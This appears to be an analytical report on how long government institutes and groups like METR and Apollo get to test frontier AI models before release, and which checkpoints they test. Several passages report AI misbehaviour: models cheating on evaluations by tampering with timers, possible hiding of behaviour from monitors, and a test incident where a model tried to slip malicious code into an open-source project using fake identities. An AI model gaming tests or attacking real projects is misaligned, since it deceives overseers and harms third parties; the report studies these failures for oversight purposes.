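Google, by contrast, opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to everyone while calling it experimental. Readers can't tell from the labels "pre-deployment" or "experimental" who could use the model on a given day, and an access window is hard to interpret without that information.

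### More tests, but more time?

*CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that CAISI, the American centre, had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them of unreleased models, when it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* gives the same count. Developers frequently gave CAISI versions with reduced or removed safeguards.

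Neither account splits the total into tests before and after release, or reports how long any test took. It is also unclear what counts as one evaluation. CAISI could count tests of a model's biology and hacking skills as one evaluation or two, and might count testing the same model again after release as another.

Some evaluations have no access window to measure, because testers don't need the developer's permission to examine a model after its release if anyone can download its weights. In July 2026, for example, CAISI and UK AISI published a joint assessment of one such model, Kimi K3. That assessment came too late to be among the 40, but the 40 may include others like it.

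The average rate of evaluations doesn't show how long each one took either. The centre signed its first agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, about 20 months before the May announcement. Counting from then, 40 evaluations come to roughly two a month, but staff could work on several at once, and could spend three days on one and two months on another.

The number is better evidence that government testing has become routine. The 2026 agreements raised the number of developers working with CAISI from two to five, though Meta was not among them. They also allow testing in classified settings and let specialists from other government agencies take part. On the day of CAISI's announcement, the UK AI Security Institute announced a partnership with Microsoft that covers tests of high-risk capabilities and safeguards. Regular contact probably saves time at the start of each test, since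 staff on both sides already know how to connect their systems.

It is unknown whether the windows have become longer or shorter. The rough estimate of one week to a month for the 2024 tests and the week or so for GPT-6.2 Astra do not show that they have shrunk, because the first is a guess at how long the work needed and the second is a probable minimum based on the dates of one exercise. Establishing a trend would require the dates of first access and release for a series of models, preferably from the same developer and institute.

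The known cases are also a skewed sample, because institutes and developers choose which tests to publicise and have little reason to announce that a test did not happen. Journalists had to ask repeatedly, and lawmakers had to send a letter, to establish that UK AISI had not seen Gemini 2.5 Pro before release. There may be other models that government testers did not see before release and that nobody asked about.

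Even if the institutes still get as many days as they did in 2024, they may get less testing done in that time. In US AISI's machine-learning tests of the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, most attempts finished within four hours. GPT-6 Astra's median successful run on Zero Energy took 42.6 hours, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The two tests are very different, but newer models can work for much longer on a single task, and testers have to let them do so to find the limits of their abilities. Running attempts in parallel does not shorten any one of them, and a second full round of tests, like the one o1 needed, would add almost two more days.

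## What periods have other testers reported?

Private research groups also test models before release, often the same ones the government institutes test. OpenAI has given early access to METR, which measures how well a model carries out long tasks on its own, and to Apollo Research, which looks for deception. METR and OpenAI have published the lengths of testing periods more often than the institutes have. Their figures for 2025 range from one to three weeks, while anonymous sources described shorter periods to the Financial Times.

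### "Just days" at OpenAI

On 11 April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had sharply reduced the time for safety testing. According to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), a summary on Investing.com, eight people familiar with the matter said the company had recently given its staff and outside groups "just days" to evaluate its models. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* adds that testers sometimes had less than a week. They had up to six months for GPT-4, released in March 2023.

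The sources blamed competition. Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)* quotes a person familiar with the testing of o3, OpenAI's next reasoning model, as saying, "We had more thorough safety testing when [the technology] was less important." A source also said that GPT-4's testers discovered dangerous capabilities only after two months of work. If so, testers with two weeks would have missed them, though GPT-4's testers probably had fewer ready-made tests to start from.

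Some of the criticism was about the tests themselves. OpenAI had committed to checking whether someone could make a model more dangerous by training it further on specialised material, for example in biology. According to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, the company had done this only with older, less capable models. A former employee also objected to OpenAI testing checkpoints still in development.

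Johannes Heidecke, who led OpenAI's safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. According to The Decoder, OpenAI also pointed to automated testing and maintained that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. Windows Central reports that OpenAI said automation had allowed it to spend less time on testing, so the company and its critics seem to have agreed that testing time had fallen.

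Automation is a fair answer for tests that a computer can run and mark. It helps outside groups less, because they have their own tests and may not have OpenAI's tools. Experts also still need to read what the model did, which took up much of the institutes' effort in 2024.

The Financial Times story has eight sources, too many to attribute it to one person's grievance, and some of the support for it comes from METR, an outside group, on the record. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025, about six weeks before the article, and METR wrote that it received an earlier checkpoint of the model a week before the release.

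The anonymous accounts don't show how long the government institutes had to test models. The sources, as retold, mention "groups" without naming them, which could include the institutes, METR, Apollo Research or a small consultancy. A tester who received one model late may have received another early.

### The periods METR and OpenAI have published

OpenAI released o3 and the smaller o4-mini on 16 April 2025, five days after the article. OpenAI (2025) wrote in the system card that METR's work on earlier checkpoints of the two models "spanned 15 days". If that work ended by the launch, it began by 2 April, so METR had been testing for more than a week when the Financial Times reported that testers had "just days". Both accounts can be true if OpenAI gave some groups much less time than others.

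METR found that o3 had a 50% chance of completing software tasks that take a skilled person about an hour and a half. It also caught the model cheating in roughly 1% of attempts, for example by tampering with the clock that timed its program. METR didn't think o3 posed significant catastrophic risks, but according to OpenAI's summary, it warned that outsiders can give only limited assurances about safety by testing a fully trained model.

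METR had longer with GPT-5, which OpenAI released on 7 August 2025. OpenAI wrote in the model's system card that METR's work "spanned 3 weeks". Lucas Sato of METR later said that the group shared an interim report with OpenAI on 1 August, six days before the launch.

METR thought even this was late. It was looking for dangers that don't depend on a public release, such as a model speeding up AI research inside the company or thieves stealing the model's weights. According to OpenAI's system card, METR noted that the best time to act on any serious risk it found of this kind would already have passed when it received access. An extra week before launch would have made little difference to that problem.

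OpenAI also answered METR's questions about how it had trained GPT-5 and whether it knew of evidence that contradicted METR's results. METR said these answers made it much more confident in its conclusions than it had been in earlier pre-release evaluations. Such answers can make a short test more useful, but they also make the tester depend on the developer's word. In its later report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI programming model, METR said it had not independently verified the company's statements and had assumed they were true.

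The GPT-5.1-Codex-Max report is unusually useful because METR published a dated log of its access. OpenAI released the model on 19 November 2025.

| Date in November 2025 | Event | Days before release |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | METR receives an early checkpoint | 15 |
| 5 | METR gets access to that checkpoint's written reasoning and sends OpenAI its questions | 14 |
| 7 | METR receives another checkpoint | 12 |
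| 10 | OpenAI answers the most critical questions | 9 |
| 11 | OpenAI tells METR to treat the 7 November checkpoint as final | 8 |
| 12 | OpenAI warns that a bug may have affected the results and that METR should ideally repeat its tests | 7 |
| 14 | METR sends OpenAI a preliminary report | 5 |

METR accurately described this as an evaluation "over two weeks", but it had the final checkpoint for 12 days and knew for only 8 of them that the checkpoint was final. The published results come from tests run in the last week, after the bug warning, except where the report refers to an early checkpoint. METR sent OpenAI its preliminary report only two days after that warning.

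Even so, the group used an automated monitor to check 385 attempts at its software and research tasks for cheating, and staff confirmed 14 cases by hand. It estimated that the model had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a person 2 hours 42 minutes, and concluded that the model was a low-risk improvement on GPT-5.

Some of METR's work remained incomplete. It could not compare its own agent scaffold exactly with OpenAI's, for what it called infrastructure reasons. It examined the model's written reasoning in only 81 attempts, some of them by an early checkpoint, and hoped to do so for all its main tests in future. It found no sign that the model was deliberately underperforming, but described its evidence on this as weak.

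METR had broader access to GPT-5.6 Sol. METR (2026) reported in June that OpenAI had provided the final checkpoint, its raw reasoning and a "railfree" version, presumably one with fewer safeguards. METR did not say how long it had access.

The evaluation did not produce a reliable measurement. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same kind of scaffold. METR estimated that the model could complete tasks of about 11 hours half the time if cheating counted as failure, and tasks of more than 270 hours if it counted as success. Leaving out the cheating attempts gave an estimate of 71 hours, with a margin of error from 13 to 11,400 hours. With more days, METR might have been able to rewrite its instructions and repeat the tests, but running more of the same tests would not have settled how to count the cheating.

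METR also worried that future models might learn to hide bad behaviour from the systems that monitor them. It said a traditional evaluation before release could not rule this out, because checking would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.

OpenAI called the testing before GPT-5.6's general release its "most extensive evaluation period yet". It combined human testing with large-scale automated tests, so "extensive" may refer to the amount of testing rather than the number of days.

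### Apollo Research and other testers

There is less information about how long Apollo Research has had. Apollo tested o3 and o4-mini before release, and for GPT-5 it ran 26 evaluations with more than 4,600 attempts in total, but OpenAI did not say how long Apollo had in either case. OpenAI did disclose that Apollo's access to GPT-5's reasoning was "rate-limited", meaning that OpenAI capped how much Apollo could request in a given time.

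Such a cap can matter as much as the length of access. If a developer allowed 300 attempts a day, running 4,600 would take more than 15 days, however many computers or staff the tester had. With a cap of 3,000 a day, the same work would fit into two days.

The table lists the published periods for METR and Apollo. The GPT-4.5 figure is how long access lasted, whereas OpenAI's figures for o3 and GPT-5 are how long METR's work lasted.

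| Model | Tester | Days | Kind of access | Version | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | METR | 7, from access to release | Early access to the model | Earlier checkpoint | METR |
| o3 and o4-mini | METR | 15, length of the work | Model, plus some of OpenAI's own test results | Earlier checkpoints | OpenAI |
| o3 and o4-mini | Apollo | Not stated | Early access to the models | Early checkpoints and launch candidates | OpenAI |
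| GPT-5 | METR | About 21, length of the work | Reasoning in some tests, plus background information | gpt-5-thinking | OpenAI |
| GPT-5 | Apollo | Not stated | Rate-limited access to reasoning | gpt-5-thinking and a "helpful only" version | OpenAI |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | METR | 15, from access to release | Reasoning, plus answers to questions | Early checkpoint, then the final one | METR |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | METR | Not stated | Raw reasoning, plus answers to questions | Final checkpoint and "railfree" version | METR |

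Apollo also had early access to GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. METR has continued to test models with developers' help, and its *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists a September 2026 evaluation of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

The testing periods METR reported for OpenAI models rose from one week to three during 2025 and then fell to about two. These changes don't amount to a trend. GPT-5 was a major release, and OpenAI may have thought that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a smaller step, needed less testing.

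Other groups' work on GPT-5 took similar lengths of time. Two outside teams spent two weeks looking for ways to hijack ChatGPT through instructions hidden in material it reads. They reported 47 findings, 10 of them notable, and OpenAI changed some safeguards before release. SecureBio, which tests models' knowledge of biology, used a "helpful only" version labelled 26 July. If the label is the version's date, SecureBio had it for at most 12 days before launch. Microsoft's testers spent "several weeks" on the model, though Microsoft is a major investor in OpenAI and so not a typical outsider.

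### What companies told the Future of Life Institute

In 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, asked companies about outside testing of their latest models. Among other things, it asked for the longest period of continuous access that any outside tester had before release. Companies could choose less than one week, or more than one, two, three or five weeks.

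OpenAI answered "more than two weeks" for o3. It would presumably have chosen a higher option if any tester had received more than three weeks, so the longest period was probably between two and three weeks. This fits the 15 days that OpenAI reported for METR.

The answer also implies an upper limit for the government institutes. OpenAI named both the American and British institutes among the outside testers of o3. If its answer about access covered them, neither had the model continuously for more than about three weeks. They may have had it for much less time, since the question was only about the longest period.

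Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer, chose "more than three weeks", but its answer is hard to rely on. It declined to name the independent organisations involved and wrote that it "intend[s] to share" its model with them, which suggests that some or all of the testing had not yet happened. Elon Musk's company xAI said it had not commissioned any independent testing of this kind before release.

OpenAI also told the Future of Life Institute that it had given testers versions without safety filters and "helpful only" versions. Testers could send more requests than ordinary customers, but OpenAI still set limits. It offered not to keep records of the tests where technically possible, but said this was not always possible with unreleased models.

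OpenAI said that testers needed its approval to publish results from pre-release testing. Its communications and legal staff had to approve METR's reports on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.6 Sol, and METR acknowledged that the company could have blocked conclusions based on confidential information. METR said that it had changed none of its conclusions because of the review, and warned readers not to treat its evaluation as formal oversight.

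The same review shows that OpenAI was willing to let a tester publish exact dates. OpenAI approved the day-by-day log for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, including the warning about the bug. That makes it less likely that OpenAI would now insist on a phrase like "a limited period of access" in a government report. But OpenAI may have been stricter in 2024, and other developers may still be.

### How far the figures apply to the institutes

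The comparison is closest for o3, because OpenAI says the two institutes received the same versions as the other outside testers, both early checkpoints and final launch candidates. All the testers faced the same launch date. An institute could have started before or after METR, but OpenAI's survey answer makes it unlikely that either started more than about a week earlier.

One to three weeks is a reasonable guess for how long the institutes had to test OpenAI's other 2025 models, because all outside testers have to wait for a usable checkpoint and finish by the same launch. The institutes' formal agreements with OpenAI might get them access sooner, or their security requirements might delay the start. Nearly all the published periods concern OpenAI, so they are poor evidence about Anthropic or Google.

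Some private groups have also had access to versions with fewer safeguards. Apollo had a "helpful only" version of GPT-5, and METR had the "railfree" GPT-5.6 Sol. The institutes' clearer advantage is that they can draw on people with classified knowledge of weapons and cyberattacks, who may recognise a dangerous answer that METR's staff would not. This can save time in judging results, but not in obtaining them.

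Secrecy can also make some access less useful to a government. When METR received the reasoning of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, OpenAI did not guarantee to delete the records. METR could accept this for tests based on published scenarios. UK AISI, which had got companies to agree to keep no logs of its tests, might have had to spend part of its access period negotiating.

The institutes also have more to test. For o3, METR concentrated on autonomous capabilities. OpenAI gave the American institute access to test cyber and biological capabilities. It gave the British institute access to test cyber, chemical, biological and autonomous capabilities, and an early version of the safeguards. Separate teams can do this work at the same time, but if the developer caps the institute's total requests, the teams have to share them. Given the same two weeks as METR, the British institute might therefore have had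 less time for each question.

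## Which version of each model was tested?

In both of their 2024 reports, US AISI and UK AISI warned that they had tested a pre-deployment version of the model and that an updated version might give different results. The difference depends on what the developer changes after the test. OpenAI improved o1 in ways that probably would have raised its scores, and a newer checkpoint of Claude Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack that the first checkpoint tested could not.

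### How a tested version can differ from the released one

The developer may keep training the model after giving it to the testers. Late training often adds little knowledge, but it can teach the model to format commands correctly or follow long instructions. It can also make the model worse at some tasks. For example, a model that has learned to refuse more requests may also refuse harmless questions about computer security.

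The safeguards may also differ. A developer may still be building them when testing starts, may switch them off so testers can assess the model's knowledge, or may strengthen them after testers bypass them.

Settings and tools can change a result considerably, even when training and safeguards are identical. In one set of cyber tests, UK AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens (short pieces of text) per task. Six of these tasks would take an expert more than eight hours. According to UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, GPT-5.5 solved five of the six on every attempt within the limit, and solved the sixth on every attempt once the institute removed the limit.

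METR had a similar experience with o1, which seemed to do worse than a model already on the market when run with METR's basic agent scaffold. After METR adapted the scaffold, partly by letting o1 choose among six options at each step, o1 performed about as well as people given two hours for each task.

Developers sometimes sell one model in several settings. GPT-5.5 Pro is GPT-5.5 with extra computation running in parallel. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) treats most results for GPT-5.5 as "strong proxies" for Pro. OpenAI tests Pro separately where it thinks the setting could affect the risks or the safeguards needed. This is a sensible way to save time, but it relies on OpenAI's judgement of where the setting matters.

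### Which o1 did the institutes test?

The institutes described their o1 as an "early version" that had trouble calling tools and formatting its output, and that lacked some of the safeguards planned for the public. But they listed it among the evaluated models as "a version of o1 released on Dec 5, 2024". Read literally, this means they tested the released model, which contradicts the first description. They probably meant to identify the product rather than the checkpoint. They gave exact technical names for the four models they compared with o1, but not for o1.

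In the system card for o1, OpenAI (2024) names the checkpoints "o1-near-final-checkpoint" and "o1-dec5-release". The institutes used neither label, and OpenAI wrote only that they had tested "a version of the o1 model". The table shows how OpenAI and the institutes described the version used in each group of tests.

| Tests of o1 | Version |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's tests of refusals, jailbreaks, invented facts and bias | o1-dec5-release |
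| OpenAI's tests of dangerous capabilities | o1-near-final-checkpoint |
| Outside experts' tests for OpenAI | o1-near-final-checkpoint, but elsewhere "various snapshots" from October to early December |
| METR's tests | "An earlier checkpoint" |
| US AISI and UK AISI's tests | "An early version" (the institutes), "a version" (OpenAI) |

The institutes most likely did not have the 5 December release of o1. They may have had the near-final checkpoint or something older. OpenAI wrote that it had improved how well o1 followed formats and instructions after the near-final checkpoint, and formatting was one of the faults the institutes had to work around. METR had similar trouble with its version and thought that about 70% of the failures it observed were probably spurious, for example because o1 used a tool incorrectly.

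The institutes acknowledged that a version better suited to using tools might perform better on many of their tests, and said they made no claims about other versions. They published their results on 18 December, the day after OpenAI launched an improved o1, so by then the public was using a model at least one version later than the one in the report, and probably two.

### The dispute over OpenAI's own scores

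OpenAI's system card caused an argument as soon as it came out. Dylan Patel, a technology analyst, complained that by OpenAI's own measurements o1 was in many ways worse than o1-preview, the version it replaced. In OpenAI's hacking challenges, for example, o1 solved 46% of the high-school tasks, 13% of the university tasks and 13% of the professional tasks at least once in 12 attempts, compared with 50%, 25% and 16% for o1-preview.

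Patel suspected that OpenAI had compressed the model too heavily or cut its thinking time to make it more usable, but he wasn't sure. An OpenAI employee who posts as Roon wrote instead that the company had run some of the tests on an earlier checkpoint that didn't follow instructions as well, and that the released model was better. He wasn't sure why OpenAI hadn't made this clearer. He also said that these tests were meant to certify that a model was not dangerous rather than to show off its abilities.

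The exchange appears in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, a critique by the blogger thezvi. His main objection was that a safety test on a weaker model can't show that a stronger one is safe. OpenAI had published the scores as o1's on the day it released the model, without saying they came from another version. He also couldn't tell which tests, if any, covered o1 pro, a more powerful setting. He hoped the two government institutes had tested the released version and thought it would be "very bad" if they hadn't. He sent OpenAI a draft on 11 December and had no substantive reply two days later.

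On 19 December, two weeks after the launch, OpenAI added a section to the card that named the two checkpoints and the tests that used each. The section confirmed Roon's account. It also showed that thezvi had overstated some points, because OpenAI said it had run its refusal and jailbreak tests on the released model. He had noticed that o1 did worse than its predecessor on one set of jailbreaks and hoped that the "real" o1 had fixed this, but by OpenAI's account the released model was the one that got that score.

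In the added section, OpenAI stated that it had run its chain-of-thought safety tests on the 5 December release. Elsewhere in the card, it described testing for deception in the chain of thought using more than 100,000 answers from o1-preview. Either the card leaves out a second set of tests or one of the two statements is wrong.

The hacking scores are a more serious problem. The tested version of o1 scored lower than o1-preview, which OpenAI attributed mostly to o1-preview being better at following instructions. OpenAI then improved o1's instruction following before release, but decided that the earlier results still applied and did not report new ones. The released o1 would probably have scored higher. The published evidence for rating o1 a low cybersecurity risk therefore came from a version with a known weakness that OpenAI had since reduced. This doesn't show that the rating was wrong,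 since even o1-preview's higher scores had led to the same rating.

### The upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet

The Sonnet report is harder to interpret, because US AISI and UK AISI described no faults or missing safeguards in the version they tested. The only sign that it may have differed from the released model is their general warning that they assessed a pre-deployment version. But they gave the technical name under which Anthropic later sold the model. They may have tested the final model before its release, or a slightly earlier checkpoint that they listed under the final model's name.

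The warning matters most for the safeguard tests. A developer can add a filter overnight, and an attack that used to work may then fail. The institutes' high success rates therefore apply to the safeguards on the version they tested. They are good evidence about the released model only if Anthropic did not change those safeguards.

The institutes' tests of o1 provided a rough check on the capability results. They used the upgraded Sonnet as a comparison, and by then they could use the released version through Amazon's cloud service. Its cyber scores were slightly higher, as one would expect if Anthropic had changed little. But the institutes had also changed their own software in the meantime, and a better scaffold could have hidden a decline in the model or produced the whole improvement.

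### Two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview

UK AISI published results for two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview, which allows a more direct comparison. One of its tests, The Last Ones, is a simulated attack on a company network with no active defenders. The attacker must complete 32 steps, from scouting the network to taking it over, which the institute estimates would take a person 20 hours.

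According to UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, the first checkpoint completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and got through 22 steps on average. No other model had completed it. The checkpoint could not complete a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which is built around an industrial control system, and got stuck on the ordinary computer network that comes before the industrial equipment.

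In May, UK AISI reported that a newer checkpoint had completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. The institute concluded that its estimates of what frontier models can do can change meaningfully when it tests a later version of the same model.

The rise from 3 to 6 could easily be luck because there were so few attempts. Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small samples, calculates how often two equally good checkpoints would produce a gap at least this large. The 20 attempts included 9 successes, and there are 167,960 ways to choose which 9 attempts succeed. In 62,120 of these, one checkpoint has at least 6 successes and the other has at most 3, which gives a p-value of about 0.37 (62,120 / 167,960). Researchers usually want a p-value below 0.05 before they rule out chance.

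The test doesn't show that the checkpoints were equally good either. The first checkpoint's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 65%, and the newer one's from 26% to 88%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real rise from 30% to 60%, the institute would need roughly 40 to 50 attempts with each checkpoint. That would take a lot of compute, since the institute allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt. Comparing the average number of completed steps would give more information from the same attempts, because the success rate counts an attempt that stops at step 30 and one that stops at step 3 as the same failure.

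Cooling Tower adds some evidence. If the first checkpoint also had ten attempts there, the rise from 0 to 3 successes has a p-value of about 0.21. Comparing the checkpoints within each simulation and then combining the results gives a p-value of about 0.07. An improvement is therefore likely, but the evidence from these attempts alone falls slightly short of the usual 0.05 threshold.

Other tests gave similar results. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about 15 cyber tests into a single index and found that the early checkpoint scored very close to GPT-5.5. It put the stronger version about seven months ahead of the trend for all models, compared with about three months for GPT-5.5. This evidence is only partly independent because the index includes UK AISI's simulations. The two versions also did not take all the same tests.

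Epoch AI also identified the stronger version as the one Anthropic gave to its selected partners on 7 April. UK AISI published its first results six days later and received its newer checkpoint only after that. If the two are the same, as Epoch AI assumes, the partners had the stronger model for about a week or more before the institute did, and the institute's "pre-deployment" results would have described a weaker model than the one the partners were already using. Neither organisation gives a technical name for the checkpoints, so this match is likely but not certain.

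The unclear names also confused the public debate. Some commentators argued that Mythos was no better at hacking than GPT-5.5, and Epoch AI found they were partly right, because some early comparisons had used the weaker checkpoint. GPT-5.5 has also been named inconsistently. UK AISI wrote that "GPT-5.5" had completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, but the caption to the institute's chart in The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* uses the name "GPT-5.5-Cyber". Epoch AI lists the two separately.

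### Versions with fewer safeguards

Testing a version with reduced safeguards gives a reasonable estimate of how dangerous the model would be if its safeguards failed, for example because someone found a jailbreak, or stole the model's weights and trained the refusals away.

OpenAI used this reasoning in its own assessment of o1. It tested models with the public version's extra safety training and "pre-mitigation" models without it. To be cautious, its safety advisers then gave the o1 with this training the same risk ratings as the one without it.

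OpenAI trains a pre-mitigation model differently from the released model in ways that go beyond refusals, so it could be better or worse at the task itself. The difference seems to have had little effect on a small test of 25 reasoning puzzles, where the pre- and post-mitigation versions of o1 scored between 57% and 60%. This is a weak check, though, because the puzzles contain no harmful content that would lead the post-mitigation model to refuse.

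Results from such versions do not show how well ordinary users are protected, or how much the public service could help a criminal. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that UK AISI similarly stressed that its tests of GPT-5.5 were controlled tests of capability and did not necessarily reflect what the public could use.

Testers need a model's final safeguards to judge how well it is protected, but these are often the last thing to be ready. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that a configuration problem kept UK AISI from checking OpenAI's updated safeguards for GPT-5.5. The institute's published finding therefore applies to safeguards that OpenAI has since changed.

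The version of o1 that the institutes tested in 2024 had some of its safeguards but not all of them, and the institutes did not say which were missing. Any remaining refusals could have lowered its capability scores. If the institutes had tried to break its safeguards, their success rate would have applied to a set of safeguards that no user ever had.

### Are late changes small?

Developers reply that the last changes before a launch rarely matter. OpenAI called its final changes to o1 "incremental" and pointed out that the base model, produced by the long initial training run, had stayed the same. City AM reports that in 2025 OpenAI also defended its testing of "near final" models.

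There are good reasons for this. A few more weeks of post-training are unlikely to add much to a model's knowledge of biology. OpenAI also updates its models constantly, and testers would never finish if every small update required a full round of new tests. Late changes also don't always make a model more dangerous, since some add safeguards.

But a small change in training can have a large effect on a model that works as an agent. Suppose that a task takes 30 commands, that a single badly formatted command ruins the attempt, and that the model otherwise knows what to do. If it formats 97% of its commands correctly, it will finish about 40% of its attempts. If late training raises the formatting rate to 99.5%, it will finish about 86%. When the institutes tested o1, they reduced this effect by helping the model recover from errors, but some of the problems remained.

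Whether a finding carries over to the released model also depends on whether the tested version succeeded or failed. If an early checkpoint can do something dangerous, the released model probably can too, unless the developer has deliberately trained the ability away. The better-trained o1, for example, is unlikely to have lost the early version's skill at cryptography challenges. An early checkpoint's failure is much weaker evidence that the released model would also fail. The early o1 solved none of the 16 Cybench challenges that had taken the fastest human team longer than 75 minutes, but the released o1 might have solved one or two of them. This is a problem for safety testing, because before a launch developers most want to show that a model cannot do something dangerous.

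The best evidence would come from running the same tests on the early checkpoint and the release version, with the same software, limits and number of attempts. The institutes already have the early scores and could test the released model like any other customer, without special access. They would have to keep their software unchanged between the two rounds, which they did not do with the upgraded Sonnet. To check the safeguards, they could test the public service a week after launch with the attacks that worked before it.

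Supporting the developers' claim also requires enough attempts. If two checkpoints each completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, their true success rates could still differ by about 40 percentage points in either direction. Testers would have to decide in advance how large a difference would matter, then run enough attempts to rule out one that large.

Developers could publish some of the necessary information with very little effort, including the name of the checkpoint that each outside group tested, the date they saved it, and a list of what they changed before the launch. OpenAI has already let METR publish similar details for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. For o1, thezvi asked how long OpenAI had "locked" the model before releasing it, and the system card still doesn't include this information.

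## What can testers find in days, and what takes longer?

In their 2024 report on o1, US AISI and UK AISI warned that users would probably find ways to get more out of the model than the testers had in their limited period of access. They had said the same about the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet a month earlier, and they also expected users to get around its safeguards more thoroughly than the testers had. In both reports, they wrote that they could have reached firmer conclusions with more testing time, more resources, more agent scaffold designs, and observation of the model in use.

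Testers can run a large set of ready-made tests in a day or two, and experts sometimes break a model's safeguards in less time than that. Learning how to get the best performance out of a model takes longer, and a few weeks may not be enough to catch a failure that happens once in several hundred attempts.

### Running the tests is the quick part

US AISI gave o1 ten attempts at each of the 40 Cybench hacking challenges and stopped each attempt after 100 messages, which makes at most 40,000 calls to the model. If each call took 20 seconds, including the time to run the model's command, the calls would take at most about 222 hours in total. If OpenAI let the testers run 50 attempts at once, they could finish in about four and a half hours. Both the 20 seconds and the 50 attempts are assumptions, since US AISI published neither figure.

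Under less generous assumptions, the full set would still have taken less than two days. It would have taken about 44 hours if OpenAI had allowed only five attempts at once, or if it had allowed 50 but every command had run to US AISI's limit of 180 seconds. The real number of calls was lower than 40,000, because an attempt ended as soon as the model submitted the right answer.

Running the tests therefore took a few days at most. The institutes' staff needed the rest of the testing period for debugging and for elicitation, which means adjusting prompts, tools and software until a test shows the model's full ability.

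Unlike debugging, which ends when the tools work, elicitation has no obvious end, because testers can't tell from a score whether another change would raise it. In the o1 report, UK AISI wrote that it could not assess the upper limit of the model's cyber abilities "given the time constraints". It had tried only one kind of agent scaffold and had not adapted it to individual tasks.

US AISI's results suggest that more elicitation, through a higher message limit, might have raised o1's score. As the models approached the 100-message limit, o1 kept solving more challenges, while the others solved few additional ones. On the same assumptions as before, testing with a 300-message limit would have taken about 13 hours of machine time. That much time can be spared, but somebody has to notice the pattern in the first results while the testers still have access.

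Testers also have to redo some of the elicitation work for each model. The institutes had tuned their scaffolds particularly to the two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and warned that this could create arbitrary differences between those models and OpenAI's. A test suite that is ready on the first day may therefore still favour the model it was last tuned for.

Extra days with o1 would not have filled every gap in UK AISI's testing. The institute had only two expert-level cyber tasks and none at the level of state hackers, and it ran no automated tests of social engineering (deceiving people to gain access). It needed more time to build such tests before o1 arrived.

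### Tasks that take people 20 hours

If each call takes 20 seconds, a full Cybench attempt takes about 33 minutes, so staff can run one, find a fault, fix it and try again several times in a day. UK AISI's software and reasoning tasks for o1 had a wider range, taking an expert anywhere from five minutes to 20 hours. The Last Ones, a later network simulation, would also take a person about 20 hours. If a model worked at a person's pace on a 20-hour task, each round of fixing and retrying would take almost a full day.

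Models are often faster than people, but a run can still take too long for testers to repeat it many times before a release. GPT-6 Astra took a median of 42.6 hours on Zero Energy. At that pace, testers could fit only seven consecutive runs into a two-week window, so they could correct their set-up at most six times. More computers would let them make more attempts with each set-up, but wouldn't give them more chances to learn from one attempt before starting the next.

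Long tasks also make it harder to know when to stop. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that the models UK AISI tested were still improving when they reached the limit of 100 million tokens per attempt. A higher limit would probably have produced more successes, but each attempt would have taken longer.

Testers can save time by starting the model partway through a task. In *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) gave Astra a summary of earlier work in which every attempt had failed, so that they did not have to run that work first. Some runs still ended before Astra could get past an early stage, so the researchers treated their rates of misbehaviour as a lower bound. Another drawback is that the testers decide what the model has already tried, and a model working from the beginning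 might have taken a different route.

### Rare failures

Other failures are hard to find because they happen rarely. If a model fails in a proportion p of runs, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent runs is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of seeing at least one is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

If a failure occurs in 1% of runs, testers have a 10% chance of seeing it in ten runs and a 63% chance in 100. They need 299 runs for a 95% chance. With 50 runs at a time, that takes a little over three hours if each run lasts 33 minutes, and more than ten days if each lasts 42.6 hours.

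The same calculation applies to abilities. One of the three Cybench challenges that only o1 solved was "noisy-crc", which it solved in one of ten attempts. If o1's true success rate was 10%, ten attempts had a 65% chance of producing at least one success. In about a third of repeat tests, US AISI would have recorded the challenge as too hard for o1.

UK AISI's tests of July 2026 are a more serious example. According to its *Incident Report*, the institute ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models to compare a new simulated network with an existing one. It had deliberately left internet access on and switched off the developers' cyber filters. In 10 of the 122 runs, a model acted against real people or organisations outside the test. In the most serious case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and created fake identities to win approval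 for it. The maintainer rejected the code, and UK AISI found no evidence of harm. Shivam, in *UK's AI watchdog catches Anthropic and OpenAI's agent going rogue in test*, dates the runs to 25 to 28 July.

Ten runs in 122 is 8.2%. If every run had carried that risk independently, an equally skilled team that ran the challenge ten times would have had about a 43% chance of seeing no such behaviour.

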